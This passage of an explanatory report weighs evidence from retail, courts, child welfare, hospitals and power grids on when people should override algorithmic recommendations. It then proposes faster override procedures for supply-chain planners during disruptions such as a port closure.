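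The best-documented delays are the waits of one to three days in the near-hard-stop trial, which probably happened because of a forgotten phone call. To measure reluctance among planners, a company would have to ask them during a disruption how likely they thought each recommendation was to be wrong, then compare their answers with the dates they acted.

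## When are people right to override?

Acting sooner helps only if the planner's decision is better than the recommendation, and many overrides are worse. This is the strongest objection to making overrides easy. Researchers studying overrides in shops and courts have often found lower profits or less accurate decisions. The exceptions are mostly cases where people had specific information that the software lacked.

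### Should a store keep a slow-selling car part?

An American retailer of replacement car parts used software to identify underperforming products and recommend removing them from particular stores. Its buyers could override a recommendation and keep the product, and they did so 71% of the time (Grand-Clément and Pauphilet, 2022, *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice*).

Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020), in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power to Override*, tested whether the buyers' overrides increased profit. The retailer followed the overrides in some stores and ignored them in others chosen at random, so a part that a buyer wanted to keep was removed only from the stores that ignored the overrides. The trial ran for 12 months and covered more than 30,000 products. Overall, the overrides reduced profitability by 5.77%.

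George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021) reports that overrides raised profitability by more than 23% for products in the growth stage, when they are new to the market. Overrides lowered profitability for mature and declining products, which make up the vast majority of car parts.

The researchers think this is because the software has no sales history for a new part, whereas buyers can ask suppliers about it. Dealers supply the replacement parts for cars under warranty and get them from the original manufacturers, so those manufacturers can see which parts are selling before an independent retailer has much data. For a ten-year-old part, the retailer's own records probably contain most of what a supplier could tell a buyer.

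These buyers did much the same job as planners, so the result applies to planners better than the evidence from medicine does. But stock in this trade turns over only about once a year, and the experiment tested routine decisions. The experiment also doesn't support banning overrides completely, because a ban would have lost the gains on new parts.

### Which forecast changes help?

*Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2009) examined more than 60,000 forecasts at four companies. Planners' changes improved accuracy on average at three of them. Larger changes tended to help more, while small ones often made forecasts less accurate. Lowering a forecast was much more likely to help than raising it.

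*Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting* (Fildes and Goodwin, 2007) reports that planners' changes cut the average percentage error by 3.6 points at the three companies that were not retailers. More than a third of the upward changes went in the wrong direction, as demand turned out lower than the software had forecast. If planners had been allowed to lower forecasts but not raise them, the improvement would have been over 20 points. Fildes and Goodwin blame optimism, which colleagues in sales and marketing encourage.

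An override can look like a mistake in a study when the planner had a different goal. At the fourth company, a retailer, upward changes raised the average error from 32% to 65%. But its planners were often estimating how much stock would prevent a shortage, so they deliberately chose figures above the most likely demand.

Newer studies also find limited benefit from planners' changes. *Forecast value added in demand planning* (Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets, 2025) combined about 147,000 forecasts from six studies and found that changes typically improved accuracy for only just over half of products. It found little sign that people made good use of information the algorithm lacked. Khosrowabadi, Hoberg and Imdahl (2022) analysed 30 million AI forecasts made for a large European retailer in 2019. KLU's *Trust the machine! Enhancing the cooperation of humans and AI* reports that planners' changes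 did not improve accuracy on average, and again points to optimism as a cause.

Overrides can cause the delay they are meant to prevent. *The Value of Auto-Replenishment* (2022) describes a field experiment in which store managers kept postponing orders when the system recommended ordering and rushed to order when it did not.

The planner who wants 210 fans instead of 100 is making an upward change, the kind with the worst record. However, her sales forecast is still 100 fans a week. She is correcting the count of fans on their way, which the strike has made wrong, so the evidence about optimistic forecasts is not a strong argument against her change.

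### What happened when buyers changed only the forecast

Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele (2025) found the opposite average result in another field experiment at a spare parts chain. In *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs*, buyers could change the demand forecast, but an algorithm still turned that forecast into a stocking decision. Profits were 4.92% higher with the buyers' changes than with automation alone.

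One plausible reason is that these buyers contributed what they knew about demand and left the calculation to the software. But the two experiments differ in other ways, so we can't be sure this explains the contrast.

The changes helped some products far more than others. The table shows the mean squared error of the forecasts, which counts large misses heavily. High-margin products are the half that earned the most in the previous year.

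| Products | Software alone | With buyers' changes |
|---|---|---|
| Growth stage | 5.98 | 2.35 |
| Established | 2.26 | 2.25 |
| High margin | 2.55 | 1.81 |
| Low margin | 2.18 | 2.69 |

The increase for low-margin products could be due to chance. But profits followed a similar pattern, and the top-earning fifth of products accounted for 97% of the net gain. Buyers did not focus their effort on those products. Among established products, they changed 82% of the high-margin forecasts and 79% of the low-margin ones.

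Kesavan and colleagues also show why even a well-informed person can make a forecast worse. Let *e* be the software's error and *d* the buyer's change. The new error is *e* + *d*, and its variance, which measures how widely the errors scatter, is

var(*e*) + var(*d*) + 2 cov(*e*, *d*)

The covariance, cov(*e*, *d*), is negative if the buyer tends to lower forecasts that are too high and raise those that are too low. Her changes reduce the scatter only when

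cov(*e*, *d*) < −½ var(*d*)

In the experiment, the changes by themselves added 2,361 to the variance. The covariance was −2,065 and counts twice, so it removed 4,130, and the variance fell by about 1,768 overall.

Suppose the fan forecast always misses by 20, half the time too high and half the time too low, and the planner always changes it by 20. If she picks the right direction, the error disappears. If she picks the wrong one, it doubles to 40. The squared error is 400 without her change and either 0 or 1,600 with it, so she has to be right more than 75% of the time to lower the average squared error. If she changes the forecast by only 10, she has to be right more than 62.5% of the time. So a planner with a decent but uncertain hunch should change the forecast by only part of the error she suspects. The small changes that Fildes and colleagues studied probably did badly because planners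 had little information to base them on, not because they were small.

### What the best judges did differently

Albright tested whether recommendations change judges' decisions in Kentucky, so her study can't settle whether the judges were right to override them. The best evidence on judges' accuracy comes from a large mid-Atlantic city.

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied 62 judges and 37,855 cases between October 2016 and March 2020. The judges could override the algorithm for any reason, and did so in 12% of cases where it recommended release and 54% of cases where it recommended detention.

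A judge who detains more people will usually see less misconduct because fewer people are free to commit it. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge released 80% of defendants, they asked how many would have missed court or been rearrested if the algorithm had released the 80% with the lowest risk scores.

The researchers could not observe whether detained defendants would have committed misconduct if released. But the court's shift system assigned cases to judges more or less at random, so lenient and strict judges saw similar defendants. For each range of risk scores, the researchers measured how defendants' misconduct varied with the judge's leniency, then extended that trend to estimate how much misconduct there would have been if everyone in the range had been released.

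An estimated 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and an estimated 69% did worse than random choice. Overall, the judges' decisions raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. Among the people the judges released, 15.9% committed misconduct. If the judges had released everyone, the estimated rate would have been 14.7%.

The other 10% of judges did better than the algorithm. They overrode it no less often than their colleagues did, and in similar cases. They may have done better because of how they used information the algorithm lacked, though the evidence for this is only suggestive. In a survey, the better judges gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, while the others gave more weight to demographic factors such as race.

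The weaker judges also overreacted to bad news. After hearing a case in which someone on pretrial release had been arrested for a serious violent offence, they became much more likely to detain other, low-risk defendants, but this did not detectably reduce misconduct. A planner could make a similar mistake by ordering extra fans because the company has just run out of kettles.

These differences were too persistent to be just luck. A judge who did one point worse than the algorithm in the first half of the data did, on average, about 0.7 points worse in the second half. Years of experience did not predict which judges did well, but former police officers were less likely to be among the better ones.

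Planners may have better opportunities than these judges to learn something useful. The judges generally decided from a written report before the hearing, which usually lasted less than five minutes, whereas a planner can phone the supplier. The study is still a warning that people who feel sure enough to override can be wrong most of the time.

### When a fault displayed the wrong risk scores

The child welfare hotline workers described earlier, in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, did better. Their software gave each report of possible abuse or neglect a score from 1 to 20. If any child's risk of removal from home scored 18 or more, the worker needed a supervisor's approval to decide against an investigation.

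For a time, database queries wrongly returned zeros for some of the information behind the scores, and the county discovered the fault only later. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, by Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, compares the scores workers saw with those the tool should have displayed.

The fault was a *natural experiment*, an event that creates a useful comparison without a researcher arranging it. Researchers could not responsibly have shown workers false scores about children on purpose. The fault changed the scores on the screen but not the families' circumstances. Workers who simply obeyed the screen would have treated a wrong 15 and a correct 15 alike, but these workers were less likely to follow the wrong scores. When a score was too low, they generally avoided dismissing a case that needed attention.

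The comparison is less reliable than a randomised trial because the zeros could affect only families with existing records, and these families may have differed from others in ways that workers noticed. Many of the errors were also small. The researchers judged scores against what the tool should have shown, so the study is evidence that workers could detect a faulty score, but it doesn't show that they could make better judgements than a correctly working tool.

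The 2020 version of the study found that workers overrode wrong scores even when they needed a supervisor's approval. The later analysis found a slight automation bias in those cases, though workers still overrode appropriately in most of them. The approval rule may have discouraged some good overrides. But the county also strongly encouraged investigations in the highest-scoring cases, and workers may have taken high scores more seriously.

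This resembles the planner's situation in a strike more than the judges' study does, because the worker could check the score against what the caller said, much as the planner can check an order against news from the supplier.

### Alibaba's buyers under lockdown

A disruption can make software unreliable without making people any better at the task. *AI vs. Human Buyers* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) compared human buyers with algorithms at Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer, while Chinese cities were going in and out of lockdown. The main comparison ran from August 2020 to November 2021 at Alibaba's online supermarket, Tmall Mart. The algorithms placed final orders themselves rather than advising the buyers.

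Buyers reacted to lockdowns by ordering more, but products managed by people sold out more often, according to Chicago Booth's *When Retail Buyers Panic, A.I. Keeps Calm*. Other retailers also wanted more stock, and suppliers took longer to deliver large orders. Linwei Xin, one of the researchers, said, as an example, that an order twice the normal size might take 30% longer to arrive and the supplier might fill 20% less of it. The more advanced algorithm estimated these effects before choosing a quantity.

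So buyers could be right that conditions had changed but still choose a worse quantity. A planner who turns to a second supplier should ask how many of the first supplier's other customers have just done the same.

The algorithms were best at managing slow-moving products, such as toilet brushes, which take up a lot of a buyer's time for few sales. People were still needed for products with frequent promotions and price changes, which require coordination with marketing, and for conversations in which suppliers share inside information. Since algorithms and people suited different products, part of the difference in their results could come from the products each managed. Three of the four researchers worked for Alibaba.

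Alibaba's algorithm had learned how suppliers respond to large orders, a factor that Liu and colleagues say earlier research on inventory control had ignored. Software that uses a fixed delivery time, like the fan warehouse's, would not account for this, so the study is not a reason to trust all planning software in a crisis.

Alibaba has since automated much more. Columbia Business School reports that by late 2025 a newer AI system managed over a million combinations of product and warehouse. Its designers built in rules that experienced planners use, such as ordering up to a target stock level. The system reduced the time products spent in warehouses without causing more shortages. As software incorporates more of what planners know, they will have fewer good reasons to override it.

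### What makes an override likely to help

The best sign that an override is right is that the person knows something specific that the software doesn't. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet describe earlier research at Alibaba's warehouses, where an algorithm recommended box sizes without accounting for items that fold or compress. Workers who knew this could use smaller boxes. But the researchers also suspected that workers sometimes chose larger boxes to save effort, so hands-on knowledge does not guarantee a good motive. A planner can test her own reason by asking whether she can name the missing fact, such as a strike at the supplier, or only feels that the recommended number looks low.

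The case for overriding is also stronger when the environment has changed, because past data become a worse guide. *Introducing Human Discretion to Predictive Analytics*, which uses data from a large retailer, finds that managers improved forecasts by overriding selectively when historical data were limited or uncertainty was high. Overrides did harm when managers were responding to pressure from stakeholders or to poorly designed incentives. A disruption brings both conditions at once, because the data are out of date and the sales team is demanding stock.

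FM magazine's *How human intervention can improve predictive analytics' performance* reports that the odds of a manager overriding a recommendation were 10% higher for a brand-new part than for a five-year-old one, and 5.71% higher for parts with volatile demand. Managers' discretion improved stocking decisions in these cases, but the small differences in odds suggest that they also overrode many recommendations where they had less to add.

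Finally, planners should prioritize large, costly errors. In the forecast experiment, almost all the benefit came from a fifth of the products. The risk of a costly error can also justify an override that will probably prove unnecessary, as in the earlier strike example. A company that judges planners only by how often they were right will discourage such overrides.

In their 2026 study of the move to AI forecasts, McKinley and colleagues found that managers consistently reduced forecasts that were too high and raised those that were too low. This is somewhat encouraging, but the finding doesn't show whether the adjustments made their companies more money.

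### Does asking for a reason filter out bad overrides?

Requiring planners to justify overrides could prevent those made without good reason. Fildes and Goodwin suggest that a similar effect explains why large changes did well. In their account, making a large change "takes some nerve" because senior managers may notice if it goes badly, so fear of blame stops planners from making one without reliable information. This is plausible, but they did not compare these planners with others who could make large changes without risking blame.

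The filter works best when it is much easier to pass with a good reason than with a bad one. Asking for evidence can do this, since a planner who expects a strike can attach the email confirming it and one who just prefers round numbers has nothing to show. But Fildes and Goodwin also observed that people readily invent explanations for random movements in sales, so a form that accepts any explanation will stop few bad overrides.

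The same requirement can prevent good overrides when the evidence is real but hard to document, such as a worried remark from a supplier. It can also favor confident planners over knowledgeable ones. The better and worse judges overrode at similar rates, so willingness to override did not indicate skill. If planners are like those judges, a stricter rule may stop a cautious planner who has good information but not a bold one who has none.

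Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues ran two field experiments at the online fashion retailer Zalando, where managers could override prices set by algorithms. The overrides could reduce profits, especially those the researchers had predicted would perform poorly. A company that can make such predictions could question the least promising overrides and leave the rest alone.

To find out whether its requirement filters or suppresses, a company could impose it on a random half of its planners and compare the two groups' results. Suppose each group handles 1,000 similar products:

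| | Overrides | Total gain | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| No requirement | 200 | $6,000 | $30 |
| Requirement | 120 | $4,000 | $33 |

The requirement raises the average gain per override, but it also prevented 80 overrides that would have gained $2,000 in total. A manager who looked only at completed overrides would miss this loss and conclude that the rule worked. If the 120 completed overrides had gained $7,000, the 80 prevented ones would have lost $1,000 overall, and the rule would have been worthwhile as long as the paperwork cost less than $1,000.

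The company would not need to know how each recommendation would have turned out, because the difference in total profit between the groups measures the effect. But it would need to count lost sales. If the warehouse orders the recommended 100 fans and sells them all, the recommendation looks perfect even if another 110 customers left without one.

It would also help to let planners record the quantity they would have chosen when they decide not to override. Planners and their managers could then see which abandoned changes would have helped, and whether the planners who considered them had specific information.

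The results of a trial in an ordinary month might still not hold in a crisis, so the company would have to assign the two groups before a disruption and keep them in place throughout it. None of the retail experiments did this.

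## Which procedures make a warranted override faster?

A company can check overrides with less delay by reviewing them after the planner acts, asking for less written explanation, or letting one decision cover many items. Each change also makes it easier to override for a bad reason, and hospitals have documented how this happens.

### Act now, explain later

Hospitals restrict which records each clinician can open, but an unconscious patient can't wait for someone to grant permission. *Break-the-glass access*, named after the cover on a fire alarm, lets the clinician open the record at once. *A Portable, Patient-Possessed Health Record* lists the usual conditions: the clinician must give a justification, the software logs the access, and someone reviews it afterwards.

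Staff may come to use the emergency route for ordinary work. Rostad and Edsberg (2006), in *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems*, examined one hospital's access logs and found that staff used the exception too often for it to count as an exception. The log was so large, and many of the reasons staff gave so uninformative, that auditing it for misuse was not feasible. *Artificial Intelligence–Based Framework for Analyzing Health Care Staff Security Practice* cites a Norwegian study in which about 45% of users had authorised their own access, opening roughly half of 100,000 patient records.

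Heavy use may mean that the normal permissions were too narrow, rather than that staff were snooping. Rostad and Edsberg suggest using the more informative reasons to work out what access staff need without an exception. Similarly, if planners use an emergency route for every promotion, the company should probably fix its ordinary route.

Automated dispensing cabinets, which are locked drug stores on hospital wards, are a closer parallel to ordering. Normally a pharmacist reviews a prescription before a nurse can take the drug out. In an emergency, the nurse can override the review and avoid the wait. That wait can be a problem. *Nurses’ perceptions of and satisfaction with the use of automated dispensing cabinets* reports 37 written comments about slow processing, especially of urgent requests, at a hospital group in Qatar whose policy allows 30 minutes for urgent drugs.

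The Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP), an American non-profit, advises hospitals to limit this route to drugs needed in emergencies, require a medication order even then, and review the removals later (ISMP, 2024). It also warns that practitioners often treat overrides as routine and that reviews are too often missing or inadequate.

In *Evaluation of Medications Removed from Automated Dispensing Machines Using the Override Function*, Miller, Shah and colleagues reviewed all 59 medication cabinet overrides at a psychiatric hospital over three months in 2006. Fifty were appropriate, and nine involved errors, including two wrong drugs, two wrong doses and three drugs with no documented order. Nurses scanned the drug's barcode in only 63% of the overrides, against a usual rate of about 97%, even though an override did not waive that check. The hospital then shortened its list of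 drugs permitted for override and required nurses to state what a drug was for before taking it.

An override can also give users access to more than they need. *ISMP urges enhanced safety measures for dispensing cabinets*, in Becker's Hospital Review, describes a fatal error in 2017 by a nurse who searched for a sedative by two letters of its brand name and could not find it. She triggered an override that unlocked more drugs, searched for the same two letters and took out a paralytic. An emergency override for planners should therefore skip the approval but keep the software's other checks, such as a warning about an extra zero.

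Later review may come too late. *Problems Associated with Automated Dispensing Cabinets* (Pennsylvania Patient Safety Advisory, 2005) describes a case in which a pharmacist noticed that a patient was allergic to morphine, but a nurse had already used the override and given the drug. The patient had no serious reaction. Planners usually have more time, since a company can often cancel a purchase order for some hours or days after sending it. Companies should review the largest orders within that time.

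For the fans, the planner would enter 210, mark the order as urgent and explain it within two working days. *Good intentions, unintended consequences* (2024) recommends that organisations record such changes and later compare both the original and the changed forecast with what happened. That comparison would discourage people from abusing easy overrides. According to *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (2024), managers may adjust a forecast to show that they have reviewed it or to look competent, especially where few people track accuracy afterwards.

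The reviewer also has to know who made the change. In *Nurses´ perceptions of automated dispensing cabinets*, 49 of 52 operating-room nurses agreed that colleagues took drugs from the cabinets every day while someone else was logged in. If planners shared a login in a busy week, the reviewer would likewise be unable to tell reliably who made each change.

### Short reason codes

Choosing a reason code saves about a minute of writing, but people choose whichever code gets them past the screen. At a Dallas hospital group, anaphylaxis, a severe allergic reaction, became the most common reason given for cabinet overrides, though the patients' diagnoses did not support this (Holder, 2007, *Establishing and Managing an ADM Override Compliance System*). The list was alphabetical, and nurses were apparently picking the first entry. The hospitals fixed the problem by putting "No Valid Reason" at the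 top.

Slight, Seger and colleagues (2013), in *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, checked whether clinicians' reasons for overriding drug interaction alerts matched the patients' records. They sampled 496 overrides by the 62 clinicians who overrode most often, and judged 68% of them appropriate. For the appropriate ones, they looked for evidence of the stated reason:

| Reason chosen | Share supported by the records |
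|---|---|
| Will monitor as recommended | 36% (43 of 121) |
| Will adjust dose as recommended | 60% (21 of 35) |
| Patient has already tolerated combination | 81% (63 of 78) |
| Other, with no explanation | 88% had a possible reason (70 of 80) |

When clinicians chose "other", the least informative code, the notes usually contained a possible reason for the override, but when they promised monitoring, they often failed to do it. These clinicians were not typical, and a possible reason in the notes is an easier standard to meet than a completed blood test. Still, the results suggest that codes should name a fact that someone can check at the time, such as "shipment held at port" rather than "will monitor stock".

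Reason codes can also be too vague to be useful. In *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*, a study of two Saudi hospitals, the most common choice was "physician approved override", which only repeats that someone overrode the alert. Users chose no reason for 38% of overridden alerts. When they typed their own reasons, 68% of the entries were nonsense such as "Gjgfh".

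An optional comment box can still be worth keeping. Samal, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*, studied a blood pressure alert that let doctors choose a reason and add a comment. In some of the 98 comments, doctors pointed out faults in the alert, such as recommending a drug the patient had reacted badly to before. In others, they said that a specialist was managing the patient's blood pressure. A planning company could use comments like these to correct its data or add a missing code.

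Doctors could bypass the same alert's reason list by choosing "remind me next visit", which needed no justification, and they did so 182 times out of 1,243. Many may have been short of time, but Samal and colleagues acknowledge that this could have been a workaround. A "decide later" button would be riskier in planning software if the original order went out in the meantime.

Shorter reasons may also let more bad overrides through. *Forecasting* (2020), a large review, reports that requiring people to document their reasons can reduce unnecessary changes, though its evidence on adjustments comes largely from laboratories. A code list can recover some of this benefit by making planners think about the event behind the change. *Hierarchical Neural Additive Models for Interpretable Demand Forecasts* (2024) describes earlier research in which forecasters used a structured method to estimate the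 effects of events. In two case studies, their forecasts were more accurate than unaided adjustments or purely statistical forecasts. So after a planner selects "port closed", the software could ask which port and until when, which would add only seconds.

### One override for a whole group

With a group override, a planner who has to correct hundreds of items in the same way would:

1. select the affected items by port, supplier or region;
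2. enter one change and one reason;
3. preview the new orders, sorted by cost;
4. set an expiry date and confirm.

A group override saves more time as the group gets larger. At three minutes each, 500 separate overrides take 25 hours, while a group override might take half an hour. *Bridging the Last Mile of Time Series Forecasting with LLM Agents* proposes an AI agent that revises forecasts through a restricted set of actions, each backed by evidence. Such an agent could prepare the group before the planner opens the screen, but a planner who merely approves the agent's list could miss an error in it.

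A mistake affects the whole group, and people may add items that don't belong in it. The Pennsylvania advisory describes staff who opened a cabinet for one patient and took out drugs for several others. A planner could similarly add a favourite product to an emergency order. The company should limit the number of items and the total cost of the change, because doubling the orders for 50 air conditioners may cost more than doubling them for 500 kettles.

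An expiry date matters because a correction can remain in place after the reason for it has ended. *JudgeCast* (2026) tests a system that adjusts forecasts automatically. In some cases, the correction needed to change direction partway through the forecast period, but the system kept adjusting mostly one way. A planner can face a similar reversal during a port closure, when she needs extra stock while the port is shut and less than usual once all the delayed containers arrive together. Some designs for emergency access to records already include time limits. In *Heart disease severity level identification system on Hyperledger consortium network*, an emergency team sets when access starts and ends.

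### Authority agreed in advance

Managers can approve some actions before an emergency. In Holder's hospitals, nurses could withdraw drugs on a short emergency list, including nitroglycerin for chest pain, at any time without a medication order, and the system did not flag this as an override. The pharmacy checked the use of these drugs every day because of the potential for abuse.

A company could similarly let each planner add up to $5,000 a week to recommended orders without approval. If fans cost $20 each, raising the order from 100 to 210 would cost $2,200, and she could do it at once. For a larger change, she would ask her manager, and the change would go ahead unless the manager refused within two hours.

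This reverses the default in the near-hard-stop trial, where a forgotten phone call left the patient without the drug. Here, if the manager misses the message, the planner's correction goes through. The company should apply this rule only to orders it can cancel, because a manager who is in a meeting might not see the message in time to stop a purchase that can't be returned.

Planners could get around a limit on single orders by splitting a $12,000 change into three, so the limit should apply to the weekly total. They could also send requests when they know the manager is away. Counting only working hours towards the reply deadline and naming a deputy would help prevent this. A harder problem is that managers may stop reading requests if most go through anyway. The company could count the requests that get no reply and lower the limit if there are many.

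The limit should also cover reductions in orders. A rule based only on extra spending would let a planner cancel a hospital's supply of gloves without asking anyone, because cutting an order saves money at first.

### A disruption mode

A company may want stricter override rules in normal weeks and looser ones in a crisis. As a hospital precedent, *Safe Medication Practices* (2007) recommends restricting or eliminating a medication cabinet's "critical override" except when the computer system is down. A supply disruption is harder to recognise than a computer failure, so the company has to decide which measurements should trigger the looser rules.

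One candidate is the *tracking signal*, which is the sum of recent forecast errors divided by the usual size of an error. Overestimates and underestimates have opposite signs, so in normal weeks they largely cancel out. Suppose the fan forecast is usually off by 15, and sales then exceed it by 20, 25 and 30 in successive weeks. The signal is 75 ÷ 15 = 5, so a trigger set at 4 would switch on in the third week.

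A signal based on sales would work badly for a port closure. Sales would change only once the shelves were empty, so the signal would react late, and the fall in sales would look like a drop in demand. Monitoring deliveries would work better. Suppose 40 shipments are due through a port each day and 5% are normally late, an average of two. A trigger set at eight late shipments would go off on the day the port closed, because none of the 40 would arrive.

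It would also produce false alarms. If each shipment's lateness were independent of the others, eight or more would be late on about one normal day in 1,400. A company monitoring 100 ports this way would therefore have a false alarm about every two weeks. Real delays cluster, since one storm can hold up many ships, so short interruptions would cause false alarms even more often.

The trigger can also be late. If a supplier's workers go on strike, goods already at sea keep arriving for the length of the voyage. A planner who hears about the strike on its first day should be able to switch the mode on herself, perhaps with a colleague's confirmation. If this were too easy, planners would start declaring disruptions to escape the usual rules, as hospital staff did with emergency access. The company could guard against this by limiting each declaration to one port or supplier and having it expire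 after a few days unless someone renews it.

False alarms do less harm if the disruption mode changes only what planners may do. JudgeCast's automatic adjustments sometimes moved a forecast in the wrong direction or made an accurate one worse, even though similar past periods had supported the change. A disruption mode that altered orders automatically could make the same mistakes across a whole port. If the mode only raises planners' limits and lets them explain their decisions later, a false alarm results in a few days of looser control.

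### Recommendations that allow for disagreement

A company can also reduce the need for overrides by changing the recommendations. Most software calculates the best plan assuming that people will carry out all of it. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet show that when people follow only part of the plan, the result can be worse than with no advice.

In their model, a person follows the advice with probability *θ* and otherwise does what she has always done. Suppose software recommends switching to a slightly cheaper supplier that needs weekly orders. A planner who accepts the switch but keeps ordering monthly will run out of stock. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet work through an abstract example with this structure, in which advice leads people into an unfamiliar situation where their old habits do harm. If rewards count half as much with each period of delay, the value of giving the advice is

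0.5 + *θ*(*θ* − 0.95)

| How often the person follows the advice | Value |
|---|---|
| Never | 0.50 |
| Half the time | 0.275 |
| 90% of the time | 0.455 |
| 95% of the time | 0.50 |
| Always | 0.55 |

The advice helps only if people follow it more than 95% of the time. Below that, recommending what they already do would work better. But this result depends on the habit. In a second version of the example, the person's habit in the new situation is better than the software's plan, and following the advice half the time gives 0.775, which is higher than the result of either always or never following it.

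Adjusting recommendations can help in practice. In the Alibaba box-size research that Grand-Clément and Pauphilet cite, the company changed its recommendations for orders where workers were more than 50% likely to overrule them. Workers then departed from the recommendations 19.3% less, and packing time fell by 4.5%.

This approach depends on a good estimate of how often people comply, and a disruption can make last month's estimate wrong. The planner and the software may also keep offsetting each other's adjustments. If a planner always adds 20% to the recommendation, the software may start recommending less, and she may respond by adding more.

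The software could also recommend a range and let the planner order any quantity within it without an override. If weekly demand for fans could be anywhere from 80 to 120, the earlier calculation gives a need for 30 to 150 fans, and the supplier's minimum narrows the order to between 100 and 150. She could then respond to a hot weekend without filling in a form. But an order for 210 would still fall outside the range, because the software counts the 120 fans that will never arrive. A range allows for ordinary uncertainty about demand, but it doesn't correct a false record. Ranges can also confuse people. Many of the experts interviewed for *Good intentions, unintended consequences* said that managers often don't grasp the difference between a single estimate and a spread of possible outcomes.

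### The fan order when a port closes

Suppose the 120 fans are on a ship bound for a port that closes on Monday morning, and the closure affects 2,000 items. Five planners and one manager must respond. Under the old procedure, each item takes two minutes to correct, one minute to explain in writing and one minute for the manager to approve. The redesigned procedure combines several of the measures above. All the times are illustrative.

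1. **Declare the disruption.** A freight company phones a planner at 9:00. She switches on disruption mode for that port and a colleague confirms it, which raises the limit on group overrides to 2,000 items.
2. **Find the items.** She filters the open orders by port, which takes 30 minutes. Searching product by product would have taken four hours.
3. **Correct the shared error.** She tells the software to stop counting shipments through the port for 14 days and to send no new orders that way. For 1,800 items, including the fans, the company has another supplier with a different route. The software recalculates the fan order as 360 − 150 = 210 and assigns it to that supplier. This step takes another 30 minutes.
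4. **Handle the rest individually.** The other 200 items have no second supplier. The five planners decide what to do about each, choose the code "port closed", and act on their own authority because each change is within their limits.
5. **Give the manager time to object.** The manager gets a summary of the group override with the most expensive orders first. If she doesn't stop it within two hours, the software releases the orders at the next scheduled time.

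| Step | Old procedure | Redesigned procedure | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the items | 4 hours | 30 minutes | 3.5 hours |
| Enter the changes | 13.3 hours | 1.8 hours | 11.5 hours |
| Give reasons | 6.7 hours | 5 minutes | 6.6 hours |
| Get approval | 33.3 hours | 2 hours at most | 31.3 hours or more |

Under the old procedure, the manager can approve some changes while the planners are still entering others, so we can't add up the last column to get the total time. The old procedure takes about 37 hours, nearly five working days, and the new one takes about three hours. Almost all of the difference comes from the manager's queue. If the company replaced written reasons with codes and changed nothing else, the planners would finish much earlier, but the last item would still wait about 37 hours for approval.

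The new procedure can't create stock if the second suppliers run short. It also doesn't remove a planner's fear of blame, which could still keep her from declaring the disruption at 9:00.

Before the correction's 14-day limit runs out, the software should ask the planner whether the port has reopened, and it should keep the correction in place until somebody answers. If the port has reopened, the software should count the 120 fans again and recommend a smaller order, or the warehouse will end up with too many. If the port is still closed, counting them would repeat the original mistake.

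## How can organisations reduce the personal risk of overriding?

A planner who could override a recommendation in seconds may still hold back because she thinks her manager will blame her if she is wrong. Electricity companies, airlines and car makers have tried to remove this kind of fear for grid operators who cut off customers, pilots who abandon landings and factory workers who stop production lines. These workers are not overriding software, but like planners, they interrupt something that would otherwise continue and may have to answer for it.

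### Cutting off customers to save the grid

When a power grid is close to failing, its operators can cut off some customers so that the rest keep their supply, which is called *load shedding*. On 14 August 2003, operators in northern Ohio did not shed enough load in time, and a local failure grew into a blackout that affected about 50 million people in eight American states and Ontario.

The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's 2004 report, *August 14th Blackout*, concluded that timely load shedding would have stopped the blackout from spreading beyond northern Ohio. It warned that operators might hesitate to cut supply if they could face lawsuits or retaliation. It therefore recommended that legislators and regulators protect operators who shed load under approved guidelines, and say publicly that doing so is not a sign of failure.

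This recommendation is based on what operators might fear, and it cites no one who wanted to cut supply that afternoon but was afraid to. Other problems could explain the inaction just as well. The alarm software at FirstEnergy, the utility at the centre of the failure, broke down that day. NERC, the body that writes North America's grid standards, later ordered the company to develop the ability to cut 1,500 megawatts around Cleveland and Akron within ten minutes. Protecting operators from blame does not help if they can't see the problem or lack the means to act.

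Two years later, governments had done little to protect operators formally. According to the Task Force's *Final Report on the Implementation of the Task Force Recommendations* (2006), some American state regulators had said informally that operators already had enough protection, and Canadian authorities thought existing laws were adequate. The federal regulator would consider limits on liability case by case. NERC had adopted standards on when to shed load, and the Task Force presumed that operators who followed them were safe from claims. It decided that no further action was needed, but noted that "retaliation can serve as a powerful disincentive" and that protection for all operators would belong in a NERC standard.

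### What the grid standards say now

Later standards require operators to act but don't give them this protection. One older standard, PER-001, required companies to give their operating staff the authority to take immediate action to keep the grid stable. NERC's *Mapping Document Project 2014-03* (2014) proposed deleting it on the grounds that mandatory standards already implied this authority. It also proposed deleting a general statement that transmission operators could take whatever actions their area needed, because more specific requirements now covered these actions.

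NERC's *Transmission Operations* (TOP-001-6) requires each transmission operator to act to maintain its area's reliability and to keep evidence that it did. Other companies must follow the operator's instructions unless they physically can't or doing so would break safety or legal rules. None of the requirements protects anyone from lawsuits or retaliation.

A duty can still protect people who cut supply, because they can say the rules required it. The duty also makes inaction harder to defend. But in this standard a "transmission operator" is an organisation, so the person in the control room may still wonder whether the company will support her. The only authority the standard requires companies to give individual staff is to approve planned outages and maintenance of monitoring and communication equipment.

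A duty to act may not protect companies from being sued. During a winter storm in February 2021, the Texas grid operator ordered local utilities to shed load, which caused blackouts over four days. Customers filed hundreds of lawsuits against electricity companies, including the utilities that had obeyed the order, according to the case summary for the Texas Supreme Court's *In re Oncor Elec. Delivery Co*.

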